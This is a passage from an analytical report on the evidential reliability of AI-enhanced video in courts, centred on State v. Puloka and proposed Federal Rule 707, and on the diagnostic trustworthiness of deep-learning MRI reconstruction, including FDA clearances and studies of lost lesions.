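Authentication is the easiest test because, under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. The bystander could authenticate the original video by testifying that she filmed it. The defence could easily authenticate the sharpened version as the output of a particular program, but it wants to use the video as a record of what the victim held, which would require evidence that the program produces accurate results.

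Courts also normally require a party who wants to prove what a recording shows to produce the original or a duplicate, which Rule 1001(e) defines as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". Criminal Legal News argues that a network's output is not a duplicate, because the network adds detail and removes some of what the camera recorded. That seems right, but the article warns defence lawyers not to rely on this objection alone. Once the other side has produced the original file, judges often treat the rule as satisfied and consider whether the enhanced version is reliable.

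Washington and some other states judge the reliability of new scientific methods by *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which a judge considers whether experts can test the method, whether others have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule 702 also requires expert testimony to be reliable. Since 2023, its text has required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

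*Daubert* suits neural networks better than *Frye* does. Under *Frye*, a judge might exclude a well-tested program because it is new, or admit a poorly tested one because a profession has adopted it. Adoption does not show how often a program makes errors, such as turning a phone into a pistol.

Finally, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its probative value. Error rates let a court measure that value. Suppose tests on similar videos show that the program draws a pistol in 60 per cent of clips where someone held one, and in 20 per cent of clips where someone held a phone. The program is three times as likely to draw a pistol if the victim had a gun than if he had a phone. Jurors who thought a gun and a phone equally likely should raise their estimate for the gun from 50 to 75 per cent. If the program drew pistols equally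 often in both kinds of clip, the picture would have no probative value, however sharp it looked. The danger is that jurors will treat a sharp picture of a pistol as near-certain proof of a gun in either case.

Jurors might also count the same evidence twice. The program calculated the sharpened video from the original, so it is not independent evidence the way a recording from a second camera would be. For example, a juror might think the blurred patch looks a little like a gun, then become sure because it looks more like one in the sharpened version.

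### Evidence of what happened and illustration of testimony

A party can also ask to show a picture only as an illustration. For example, an animation might help the jury follow a witness's description of a car crash. The testimony is the evidence, and the other side can cross-examine the witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, keeps such aids out of the jury room unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. A security video, by contrast, can be evidence of what happened even if nobody saw the event.

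Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Seattle television station KING 5 that courts should treat AI video as a visual aid, like a reconstruction of how an accident might have happened. This works for an obvious animation, but a sharpened video looks like footage, and the pistol in it does not come from a witness's account. The video can't illustrate the testimony of a witness who did not see the victim's hand. If she did see a pistol, her testimony is the evidence, and the video only makes it more persuasive.

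A witness who watches the sharpened version before the trial may also come to remember the pistol. Lawyers can avoid this by showing her an enlarged part of the original with the hand circled, which directs her attention without adding an object.

### State v. Puloka

In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, and the state charged him with three counts of murder. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he argued that he had tried to calm a violent dispute, fired in self-defence and killed two bystanders by accident. Someone filmed about 10 seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. The court had already admitted the original video when the defence asked to show an enhanced version.

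The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and described himself as a videographer and filmmaker. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence*, he acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He had enhanced seven videos, and the defence planned to use at least one of them. He testified that the phone video had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges. He enlarged and sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, then processed it in Adobe Premiere Pro.

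He could not explain how Topaz's software determined what detail to add. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he did not know what videos the company had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that the company's algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. He testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the program had added and removed information and changed shapes and colours. He considered the result a fake video that made forensic analysis impossible. He also cited warnings about AI enhancement from SWGDE, the working group whose processing guidelines many US examiners follow.

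The enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original, or about four times as many along each side, so roughly 15 of every 16 pixels were new. This increase received much of the attention, but an accepted method such as bicubic interpolation would have added just as many pixels when enlarging the video by the same factor. The changed shapes and lost information were better reasons for doubt. The defence had no validation tests, so the court could not know how often the program altered a detail that mattered.

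Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Because the technique was new to criminal trials, the defence had to show under *Frye* that the relevant community accepted it. The judge decided that this community was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence also cited no court decision or publication that approved such a video as evidence.

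The video also failed Washington's versions of Rules 702 and 403. McCullough wrote that it "does not show with integrity what actually happened". He expected it to cause "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to Gizmodo, and feared a long dispute about the software during the murder trial. Both sides used the original video instead. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole the following month.

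The choice of community largely determined the outcome under *Frye*. Film and video producers use Topaz widely, according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, so a court that asked them might have found general acceptance. But they mainly need a picture that looks good, and Blau and Michaeli's theorem shows that making an image more realistic can make it less accurate. Forensic analysts were therefore a better choice. Researchers who study image reconstruction would also have been a reasonable choice because they have measured false detail directly, but their evidence would have done little to help the defence, since nobody had tested the program on videos like this one.

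### What the ruling settles

McCullough's ruling in *Puloka* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other judges, although they may find its reasoning persuasive. The ruling also depended on a weak case for admission, which relied on an expert who knew little about his software. A party with a well-tested program and a better-informed expert could distinguish its case from *Puloka* without arguing that the judge was wrong.

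The law firm Duane Morris notes that the judge gave weight to the original being available and usable, and suggests that a court might decide differently if there were no alternative. That argument is seriously flawed because the less usable the original is, the more detail the network has to supply. A poor original therefore makes an enhanced version more useful to the party offering it but less likely to be accurate. Better testimony about how the program works, which the firm also mentions, would be a stronger reason for a different result.

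By December 2025, no published US decision had approved video enhanced by generative AI as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed McCullough's ruling, according to Criminal Legal News. Juries may still see such video, because trial judges make many decisions about evidence without publishing them, and a judge may not rule at all if the other side does not notice or object to the enhancement.

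The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares *Puloka* with the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin and concludes that courts are improvising and may reach inconsistent results. In the Rittenhouse trial, prosecutors wanted to use an iPad to zoom in on a video. The defence objected that the tablet might add pixels, and the judge required the prosecution to show that zooming would not alter the picture. Lawyers can therefore raise the same objection to an ordinary zoom as to a generative program, although the risks are very different.

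### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

The most prominent attempt at a uniform standard is proposed Federal Rule 707, which is not in force as of December 2026. The draft that Furman's committee published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony when a person presented it. The comment period ended in February 2026, and many commenters called the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Association for Justice also objected to the rule's breadth, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

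On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed on a narrower draft but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

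The rule would not have applied to a case like *Puloka*, even in federal court, because the defence called an expert. It would matter more if a police officer ran a video through an enhancement program and presented the result without knowing how the program worked. The committee had this kind of witness in mind, and gave the example of a person who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system.

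The rule's wording determines whether it would cover the officer's video. The revised draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A super-resolution network predicts pixel values, so it probably fits the definition, although the drafters seem to have had other uses in mind. The evidence must also be something that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. An analyst who inferred a pistol from a few dark pixels would be giving an expert opinion, which is a good reason to apply the same standard to a program that draws a pistol from those pixels.

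A party could argue that the rule doesn't cover an enhanced video because a video is a picture, not an opinion. That argument would be stronger if the rule instead used the term "computer-generated conclusions", which Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A video sharpened to show a pistol implies a conclusion but does not state one. If the committee wants the rule to cover enhancement, its explanatory note should mention enhanced images.

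The draft note already lists questions that suit an image network. A judge would consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. If nobody can explain it, the judge should usually exclude its output, but the party could still get it admitted by proving a low error rate. This exception is sensible because even a complete explanation of the network's calculations would not show how often it adds false details, such as a gun.

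Existing rules may already do most of what a new rule would. The Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already applies to AI-generated evidence (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that experts must show that their AI tools are reliable, but sees a gap when other witnesses report what such a tool produced. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The same gap would exist for an officer who presents a sharpened video. Until a new rule closes it, a judge could still exclude the video under Rule 403 or demand proof that the sharpening process is accurate before accepting the video as authentic.

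Ontario's draft rules for civil courts are broader. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is reliable. The requirement would apply to material that the party acknowledges was made wholly or partly by AI, so it should cover an enhanced video. If a party hides the use of AI, the court would presume the material inadmissible, which gives lawyers a strong reason to disclose an enhancement. Many would struggle to provide the training data, however, because software companies often keep it secret.

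The Ontario draft lets the judge decide whether a party must reveal its prompts. Prompts matter when someone enhances a picture with a chatbot. A request to "make the gun clearer" assumes there is a gun, so the resulting picture is poor evidence that there was one. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, says a court might refuse to admit evidence if a party withholds the prompt.

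### Synthetic video and bare claims of fakery

*State v. Horcasitas* concerned a video that AI had created from scratch, rather than an enhanced recording. A victim's family showed the video of him at the sentencing of the man who had killed him. The synthetic victim forgave the defendant in words that the victim's sister had imagined. The judge treated the forgiveness as genuine and sentenced the defendant to 10.5 years. The Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence on 30 September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). It did not object to the genuine recordings in the presentation, but it found the synthetic part unreliable even though everyone knew that it was artificial.

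No recording of the victim contained those words, whereas an enhanced video starts from a recording of the event. Part of the court's reasoning still applies to both. Telling viewers that a picture is artificial does not make it accurate, and the judge in *Horcasitas* relied on the video despite knowing how the family had made it.

The Iowa Supreme Court dealt with the opposite problem on 9 October 2026 in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated the video but offered no evidence that it had. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that the defendant's speculation did not raise a genuine question, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence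 suppressed* (Brown, 2026).

When a lawyer objects to an enhanced video, the other side already admits that software altered it, so the dispute is about whether the alterations are accurate. A separate draft federal rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), therefore fits enhancement poorly. The party challenging an item would have to present evidence that generative AI fabricated it "in whole or in part", and the party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The judge could find that a video is an authentic output of Topaz without learning whether the pistol in it was real.

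Nobody knows how often courts have to deal with enhanced images. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of federal judges in which 15 of the 931 who replied said a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed replied, and the survey counted suspected fakes rather than openly enhanced images.

### Interpolation and sharpening

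Defenders of AI enhancement can argue that courts already accept pictures containing pixels that no camera recorded, because bicubic enlargement calculates new pixels and sharpening changes recorded ones. If these methods are acceptable, rejecting a newer one that produces a clearer picture may seem arbitrary.

The argument is right that older methods can add false structure. One common version of cubic interpolation calculates a pixel halfway between two recorded neighbours by giving each of them a weight of 9/16, and the next pixel on either side a weight of −1/16. In a row with values of 0, 100, 100 and 100, the new pixel in the middle is

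(9 × 100 + 9 × 100 − 0 − 100) / 16 = 106.25

The enlarged picture has a faint bright line beside the dark edge because the pixels there are brighter than any that were recorded. Sharpening can produce stronger lines like this, and might make a crease in a jacket look like a strap.

But the formula determines the size of this error. Unlike a network trained on photographs of armed people, it cannot turn a vague dark patch into a detailed pistol, because it contains no information about pistols.

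The comparison shows that whether a method uses AI is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting its images, though it doesn't justify treating the two methods alike. Judges should consider how far a method can depart from the recorded data and whether anyone has measured its errors. A severe sharpening filter deserves scrutiny even if it involves no learning, and a network could become acceptable if forensic analysts tested it as thoroughly as they have tested the older methods.

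Even the original recording may contain guessed detail, since many phones apply learned processing before they save a file. A court usually can't undo that processing, but it can avoid adding more guesswork through further enhancement.

### Exclusion, leads only or conditional admission

Courts could respond to enhanced images by excluding them all, by tolerating them only as investigative leads, or by admitting them under strict conditions.

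Excluding all enhanced images avoids long arguments about software and keeps jurors from seeing invented details that they might find hard to forget. Little is lost when the original shows enough. But a complete ban would treat all methods and questions alike. Software that combines several frames may rely mostly on recorded information. A reading of a number plate is also definite enough for a court to test. If a program had a measured error rate for blurred plates, a jury might reasonably hear that it read the first character as a B, and how often it mistakes an 8 for a B.

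If enhanced images were used only as leads, detectives could look for better evidence without showing the images to a jury. But an invented face can still mislead detectives and witnesses, so a court should require evidence that does not depend on the enhanced image. The defence should also learn whether a witness saw the image before identifying the suspect. A leads-only rule also would not help a party who already knows who was present and wants to prove what someone did, as in *Puloka*.

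As a general rule, courts should admit enhanced images only under demanding conditions. The party offering the image should produce the original, and the jury should see the original before the enhanced version and be able to return to it. The other side should receive the software, its settings and the processing log early enough to run its own tests. The party offering the image should also prove an error rate for the specific question the jury must answer, such as whether an object is a gun or a phone.

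A test for the shooting video would use clips with similar distance, lighting, blur and compression, some showing guns and others showing phones. If the program drew no pistols in 300 phone clips, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would draw one in fewer than 1 per cent of such clips. The same result from 30 clips would rule out only rates above about 10 per cent. The testers should also ask people to judge the clips with and without the enhanced version. If viewers recognise more of the real guns but also see guns in more of the phone clips, the program may only have made them more inclined to see a gun.

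Few programs could meet these conditions today. Criminal Legal News, which is written for the defence side, reports that nobody has published forensic validation or error rates for consumer programs like the one in *Puloka*. Conditional admission would therefore exclude most sharpened images of faces, hands and weapons for now. Its advantage over a complete ban is that developers and police laboratories would know what evidence could get such images admitted.

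### A defendant with only a blurred video

These conditions are hardest to justify when a blurred video is the only evidence that helps the defendant. Validation is expensive, and the defendant may not be able to afford it. Convicting an innocent person is also much worse than spending an hour of court time on confusing evidence.

Two US Supreme Court decisions suggest how far a ban could go. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), a woman accused of killing her husband had remembered new details under hypnosis, which can also lead people to invent memories. The court held that a state could not automatically bar a defendant's own testimony because hypnosis might have distorted it. But in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), it upheld a ban on lie-detector evidence in military trials, even when the accused wanted to use it. An enhanced video is closer to the lie detector, since excluding it does not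 stop defendants from giving their own account. A complete ban might therefore be upheld, but a hearing on the particular video, as in *Puloka*, is fairer to the defendant.

The burden of proof is a good reason for courts to be somewhat more flexible with the defence. In most states, once a defendant has raised self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 5 per cent chance that the victim had a gun. The program with known rates of 60 and 20 per cent draws a pistol, which raises the chance to about 14 per cent. Some jurors might regard that as a reasonable doubt. The same program would be far too weak to prove a prosecutor's claim that a defendant was armed. A judge could therefore accept a higher error rate from the defence, but the rate still has to be known, because without it nobody can tell whether the picture should change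 the jury's estimate.

The defence should also disclose every version it made, and so should the prosecution. If each program has a 20 per cent chance of turning a phone into a pistol, and an expert tries ten programs whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one version shows a pistol is about 89 per cent. Jurors who saw only a version with a pistol would not know that other versions showed a phone.

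It may often be enough for the defendant to show that the blurred video does not rule out a gun, without producing a sharp image of one. An expert can test this without a neural network by filming an actor holding first a gun and then a phone, from the same place as the original video, with the same model of phone and in similar light. If both objects produce the same kind of dark patch, the jury can see that the video doesn't show which one was there. If only the gun produces a patch like the one in the original, the defendant has much better evidence than a pistol generated by software.

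## Whether clinicians should rely on network-reconstructed images

Radiologists often can't set aside a network's image and use the original, as a judge can with an enhanced video, because the network's image may be the only one the scanner provides. All the major MRI manufacturers offer learned reconstruction, according to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. In 2025 alone it cleared at least 255 for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Hospitals are unlikely to give these tools up, so radiologists need to know which findings they can trust, and at what settings.

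### How reconstruction networks reach the market

Most imaging devices in the United States belong to class II, the middle of three risk classes. The manufacturer files a 510(k) notification, and the FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The approved use is often as broad as producing images of the whole body. For such broad uses, manufacturers generally submit laboratory tests, sample images and overall ratings of image quality rather than results for particular diagnoses.

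Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but wrote in their own names, defend this approach by arguing that nobody could test a scanner for every disease. They also warn doctors not to assume that anyone has evaluated a device for every use. A manufacturer can choose to test a device on a specific task and add that task to its approved uses.

A device can be cleared even if it differs greatly from its predicate. In June 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Sonic DL, GE HealthCare's software for highly accelerated MRI. The predicate, an earlier version, made two-dimensional films of the beating heart. The new version added a second network for three-dimensional scans of any part of the body, at up to twelvefold acceleration. GE argued that for both versions "the primary question of safety and effectiveness is that of image quality" (from the copy of its summary at Innolitics), but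 an image of excellent quality can still omit a lesion that the patient has.

In Europe, most MRI acceleration tools are CE-marked as class IIa devices, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent body checks the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. European law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so outsiders can usually learn more from the American regulatory filings.

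The FDA relaxed its position on some decision-support software in January 2026, but software that removes noise from images still counts as a medical device, an outside expert said in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

### What manufacturers tested for lost lesions

GE tested Sonic DL for lost lesions in several ways. The company inserted unfamiliar objects into real scans, found that the network preserved them and concluded that the risk of hallucination was low. It did not publish the number of objects or scans, so readers cannot calculate how high the risk might still be.

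A model observer also searched the images for faint objects. It detected them about as well in network reconstructions at eightfold acceleration as in parallel imaging at fourfold, and about as well in network reconstructions at twelvefold as in parallel imaging at eightfold. This is better evidence than a quality score because it measures whether the objects can be found. But the comparison would not penalize the network for missing an object too faint to show up in either scan.

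Three radiologists then rated 120 series of images from 54 people, six of them healthy, and noted any disease they saw. Their notes agreed with those for conventional accelerated images, but GE's public summary does not include the number of lesions or disagreements.

For brain scans, GE recommends four- to sixfold acceleration on a 1.5-tesla scanner, six- to eightfold at 3 tesla and eight- to tenfold at 7 tesla. Most of these figures exceed the two- to fourfold range in which hallucinations are probably rare. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because a three-dimensional scan can skip data in two directions, which helps the coils separate the overlapping copies. Still, years of good experience with slower two-dimensional scans do not show that these faster ones are safe.

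GE warns that small, faint lesions may be harder to detect at very high acceleration and tells clinicians to use their best judgement, but the image may give them little to judge by. Delfino and colleagues show a brain scan to which researchers had added a lesion. Both a conventional method and a U-Net showed the lesion at fourfold acceleration, and neither showed it at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image looked too poor to use, but the U-Net's looked good enough for a diagnosis. It also had a lower pixel error than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. Radiologists therefore need to know the acceleration factor as well as see the image.

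Other FDA clearance files contain less evidence. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an update to AIR Recon DL, GE's denoising software, using an earlier version of the product as the predicate. GE had inserted small, faint objects into the raw data of four brain scans. Their contrast stayed about the same while the noise fell, according to Innolitics. One radiologist also reviewed 34 sets of images and called their quality excellent. Four scans are enough to show that a network does not routinely fade faint objects, but they are too few to show that it rarely erases one.

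The manufacturer of another product, SubtleHD, counted a reader score as a pass if it was significantly better than the score for the original images or "not statistically significantly different", according to the copy at Innolitics. Small studies pass such a test easily, because a real decline may not reach statistical significance with few images. A sounder test sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and passes the software only if the data rule out a larger one.

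### Accelerated scans for suspected stroke

In *Ultrafast Brain MRI with Deep Learning Reconstruction for Suspected Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Altmann, Grauhan and colleagues scanned 211 people with a suspected stroke twice, once with conventional MRI, which took 14 minutes 18 seconds, and once with a network-reconstructed protocol, which took 3 minutes 4 seconds. Three readers looked for strokes in both sets of images. Doctors confirmed a stroke in 79 of the participants.

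The researchers asked whether the two scans were interchangeable. As *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests* explains, this method does not require the true diagnosis. It relies on the fact that two readings of the same conventional scan sometimes differ, and measures how much more often they differ when one of them uses the new scan:

index = P(new and old readings disagree) − P(two old readings disagree)

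The index is the rate at which a conventional and a fast reading disagree, minus the rate at which two readings of conventional scans disagree. If those rates are 8 and 6 per cent of patients, the index is 0.02. Altmann and colleagues set the limit at 0.05 and obtained −0.002, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.004, so switching from conventional to fast scans would probably add no more than about four disagreements per 1,000 patients.

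The fast scans were also interchangeable with the conventional ones for locating the stroke and detecting other important findings, such as tumours and tiny bleeds. Readers rated 77.1 per cent of the fast scans as excellent, compared with 61.9 per cent of the conventional ones, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning MRI Have an Impact in Suspected Stroke Cases?*.

This is good evidence for using the same protocol to look for an acute stroke. The patients actually had the faster scan, so the result reflects errors from both the missing data and the network. The faster scan also saves 11 minutes, which matters when treatment is urgent.

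### What an interchangeability study can miss

The index can be zero even when the fast scan loses lesions. Suppose radiologists independently misjudge 5 per cent of patients on conventional scans. Two of them will disagree about 9.5 per cent of patients. Suppose also that fast scans are clearer, which cuts ordinary mistakes to 3 per cent, but omit the lesion in another 2 per cent of patients. A radiologist using fast scans is still wrong about 5 per cent of patients, and those readings still differ from a colleague's readings of conventional scans in 9.5 per cent of patients, so the index is zero.

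A second radiologist can often catch a colleague's oversight, but no number of readers can find a lesion that the image doesn't contain. Readers of the fast scans would even agree with each other more often than before, because they would all miss the same lesions. Researchers could expose this problem by publishing every case in which all the readers of a patient's fast scan disagreed with all the readers of the slower one.

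Granstedt and colleagues add that a network can harm more patients than conventional reconstruction even if it makes fewer serious errors, because its errors look plausible. If doctors notice 8 of 10 errors in conventional images but only 1 of 5 in the network's, they miss 2 errors in the conventional images and 4 in the network's.

The study was also small and took place at a single hospital. Even if the fast scans lost none of the 79 strokes, the true rate of loss could be as high as 3.7 per cent. A result for strokes may not apply to other lesions, and Altmann and colleagues did not take the contrast-enhanced images that radiologists use to look for small brain metastases.

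Later stroke studies have not filled these gaps. *Shortening MRI scanning time for acute ischemic stroke* (Jiang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested three acceleration rates on 69 patients but compared image quality, noise and contrast rather than diagnoses. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, two readers often disagreed about individual images, and one of them read only part of the set. The researchers concluded that establishing equivalence would require a larger trial at several hospitals.

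### Faster prostate scans

The prostate review covers 33 studies published up to March 2025. Networks shortened the main anatomical scans to between 13 and 64 per cent of their usual length. In one study of 77 men, a protocol of 3 minutes 28 seconds performed about as well as a standard examination of 25 minutes 45 seconds, although much of the time saved came from leaving out the contrast agent and some views.

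The reviewers could combine only ratings of image quality in their meta-analysis. For the anatomical scans, the network images scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on average (confidence interval −0.39 to 1.39). The difference was not significant, but the images may still have differed in quality, since the interval includes both a clear loss and a large gain. The results also varied greatly between studies, and there were signs that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

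The evidence on diagnosis is encouraging but limited. Thirteen studies looked at PI-RADS, a five-point scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion appears, and most found that radiologists gave similar scores with both kinds of image. The reviewers could not pool results on diagnostic accuracy because only one study gave enough detail. The studies of the anatomical scans had a median of 46 participants, and some included only men whose lesions were already visible on conventional MRI.

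Doctors had also used conventional MRI to decide where to take biopsies. A cancer visible only on a network's image might never have been biopsied, so it could have counted as a false alarm. This probably made the networks look worse than they were. But no study had used the networks' images to guide biopsies, so it is unknown how well that works.

### Few studies look for small lesions

The 93 published studies of approved MRI acceleration tools included about 12,000 patients, but only 27 of the studies clearly assessed small lesions. Another 29 did not, and it was unclear whether the remaining 37 did. By contrast, 87 rated how the images looked, and 84 measured noise or contrast over large areas.

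The gap in evidence is widest for the scanner manufacturers' own tools, which are also the hardest to check. Only 18 of 82 studies of these tools clearly assessed small lesions, compared with 9 of 11 studies of independent programs, which work on finished images and leave the input available for comparison. Only seven of the 82 studies concerned the adult brain, and four of those seven were about the pituitary gland. The manufacturers supplied the list of studies, so it may also favour good results.

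Many of the remaining studies measured some kind of diagnostic performance, which would reveal a tool that often hid disease. But a study can get a good overall result from large tumours and provide little evidence of whether the tool would hide a metastasis 3 millimetres wide.

### Who is responsible for a missing lesion

When a detection program marks a suspected tumour, the radiologist can check the same place in the scan and disagree, but a reconstruction network usually leaves no conventional scan to check against. The moderate risk class of reconstruction tools suggests that radiologists may still be responsible for the results, but nobody has made clear how they should evaluate the tools without a conventional scan. In the United States, the American College of Radiology's accreditation programme sets quality requirements for outpatient MRI, but many countries have no clear rules on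 how good an image must be for a given diagnosis.

Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls would be fairer. If the image omits a lesion, a radiologist who reports none has not misread it. The hospital chose the acceleration factor, and the manufacturer trained and tested the network. The radiologist should answer for ignoring a conflict between two sequences, or for using a fast scan to rule out something it was known to show poorly.

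Courts may disagree, because a manufacturer that has warned about small, faint lesions can argue that clinicians accepted the risk. Hospitals should therefore record who approved each fast protocol, for which diagnoses and on what evidence, so that blame does not fall by default on whoever signed the report.

### When a faster scan is worth some lost lesions

Hospitals also harm patients if they reject every tool that might erase a lesion from the image, because slower scans mean longer waits and more motion blur. The calculation below uses made-up figures to show how the balance between these harms depends on the purpose of the scan.

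Suppose a fast examination takes two thirds as long as a conventional one, including the time to position the patient. The hospital uses the freed third for people waiting for a screening scan, 5 per cent of whom have an important lesion. The fast scan breaks even if the share of lesions it loses, compared with a conventional scan, is

m = f × w × q / p

Here f is the share of time freed, q is the share of the waiting people with a lesion, and p is the share of the current patients with one. The factor w is the share of the benefit of finding a lesion that depends on scanning the waiting people now. It is 1 if they would otherwise never have a scan, and might be 0.1 if they would only wait a few months.

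For every 1,000 screening scans, the time saved allows about 333 more, which find about 17 lesions. If finding each of these is worth a tenth as much as finding one in the first 1,000 people, because the person would have had a scan later anyway, the gain equals 1.7 lesions. The first 1,000 people have 50 lesions, so the hospital can miss up to 3.3 per cent of them without losing more than it gains.

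For surgical planning, suppose that 30 per cent of patients have a second lesion that would change the operation. The gain is the same, but 300 of every 1,000 patients have such a lesion.

| Purpose of the fast scan | Break-even loss if others would get no scan | Break-even loss if others would only wait |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 33% | 3.3% |
| Surgical planning | 5.6% | 0.6% |

The limit for surgery should probably be lower still, because a surgeon may have only one chance to remove a lesion, while a screening programme may find a missed one at the next round. Invented lesions matter more in screening, where most people are healthy. If the fast scan caused false alarms in an extra 1 per cent of the 950 healthy people, nine or ten of them might have needless biopsies, and that harm could outweigh a gain of 1.7 lesions.

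Less movement can justify a fast scan even if the hospital has no waiting list. If blur hid 5 per cent of lesions in the long scan and 2 per cent in the short one, the short scan would show more lesions overall as long as it lost fewer than about 3.1 per cent of the rest in other ways. For a restless patient, the figures might be 20 and 8 per cent, which would raise the limit to 13 per cent. A fast scan could then be the better choice even before surgery. But radiologists can see blur and repeat the sequence. If repeats recovered four fifths of the lesions hidden by blur in each scan of the first example, the limit would fall from 3.1 to 0.6 per cent.

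This balance is the same whether the network or the shorter scan loses the lesion. In the study of 94 brain metastases, the fast scan missed five, or 5.3 per cent. That is above the limit for screening when people would only wait, and far above the corresponding limit for surgery, although the protocol was unusual. To show that the loss is below 3.3 per cent, a trial would need about 90 lesions with none lost. To show that it is below 0.6 per cent, a trial would need more than 500, and few studies of small lesions include close to that many.

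Patients' time in the scanner room may also fall by less than the advertised cut in scan time. Across 7,346 examinations on ten scanners, one independent tool cut the time patients spent in the room by up to 41 per cent. A manufacturer's tool cut scan time by up to 27 per cent but hardly changed the time in the room. In CT, the benefit is a lower radiation dose, and whether it outweighs the harm again depends on how many small lesions the lower dose hides.

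### Safeguards in the hospital

Radiology departments should set a maximum acceleration for each purpose instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs the scanner. GE's recommended ranges for Sonic DL are a reasonable start, but GE based them partly on average performance, so the lower end of each range makes more sense when a small lesion would change treatment.

A hospital should test a reconstruction tool on its own scanners and patients before relying on it. The prostate review suggests running the fast sequences alongside the conventional ones at first, and replacing less important sequences before those the diagnosis depends on. It also recommends side-by-side review sessions, with referring doctors if necessary, and monitoring biopsy results after the change. If the hospital uses detection software trained on conventional images, staff should test that too, because such software has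 performed worse on network-reconstructed images.

A local test can reveal a badly chosen protocol or an unexpected change in contrast, but not a rare error. If a hospital compared scans of 50 patients with a lesion and found that no lesions had been lost, the true rate of loss could still be nearly 6 per cent. Hospitals with the same scanner and software could pool their results to get a more useful upper limit on that rate.

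They also need to repeat the test when the software changes. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that final FDA guidance from August 2025 lets a manufacturer agree on certain updates in advance and make them after clearance without a new application. If the hospital keeps raw data from some patients with small lesions, it can process the same scans with the old and new versions, and any difference must come from the software.

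Combinations of networks need their own test. Hall reports in *AI-Powered MRI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance* (2026) that the FDA cleared SwiftMR, an image-enhancement program, in April 2026 for use with the scanner manufacturers' own networks. If the first network adds a false vessel, the second may sharpen it. Granstedt and colleagues warn that several low-risk models can form a high-risk system.

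For findings that would change treatment, the hospital should keep at least one conventional sequence. In the stroke study, the FLAIR sequence took 3 minutes 20 seconds with conventional MRI and 1 minute 22 seconds with the network. Using the conventional version would have lengthened the fast examination from 3 minutes 4 seconds to about 5 minutes, still about a third as long as the conventional one. The right sequence depends on the disease, and for brain metastases it would be a contrast-enhanced one. If metastases disappear from a fast scan, a doctor should confirm this with a conventional scan before stopping treatment on that basis.

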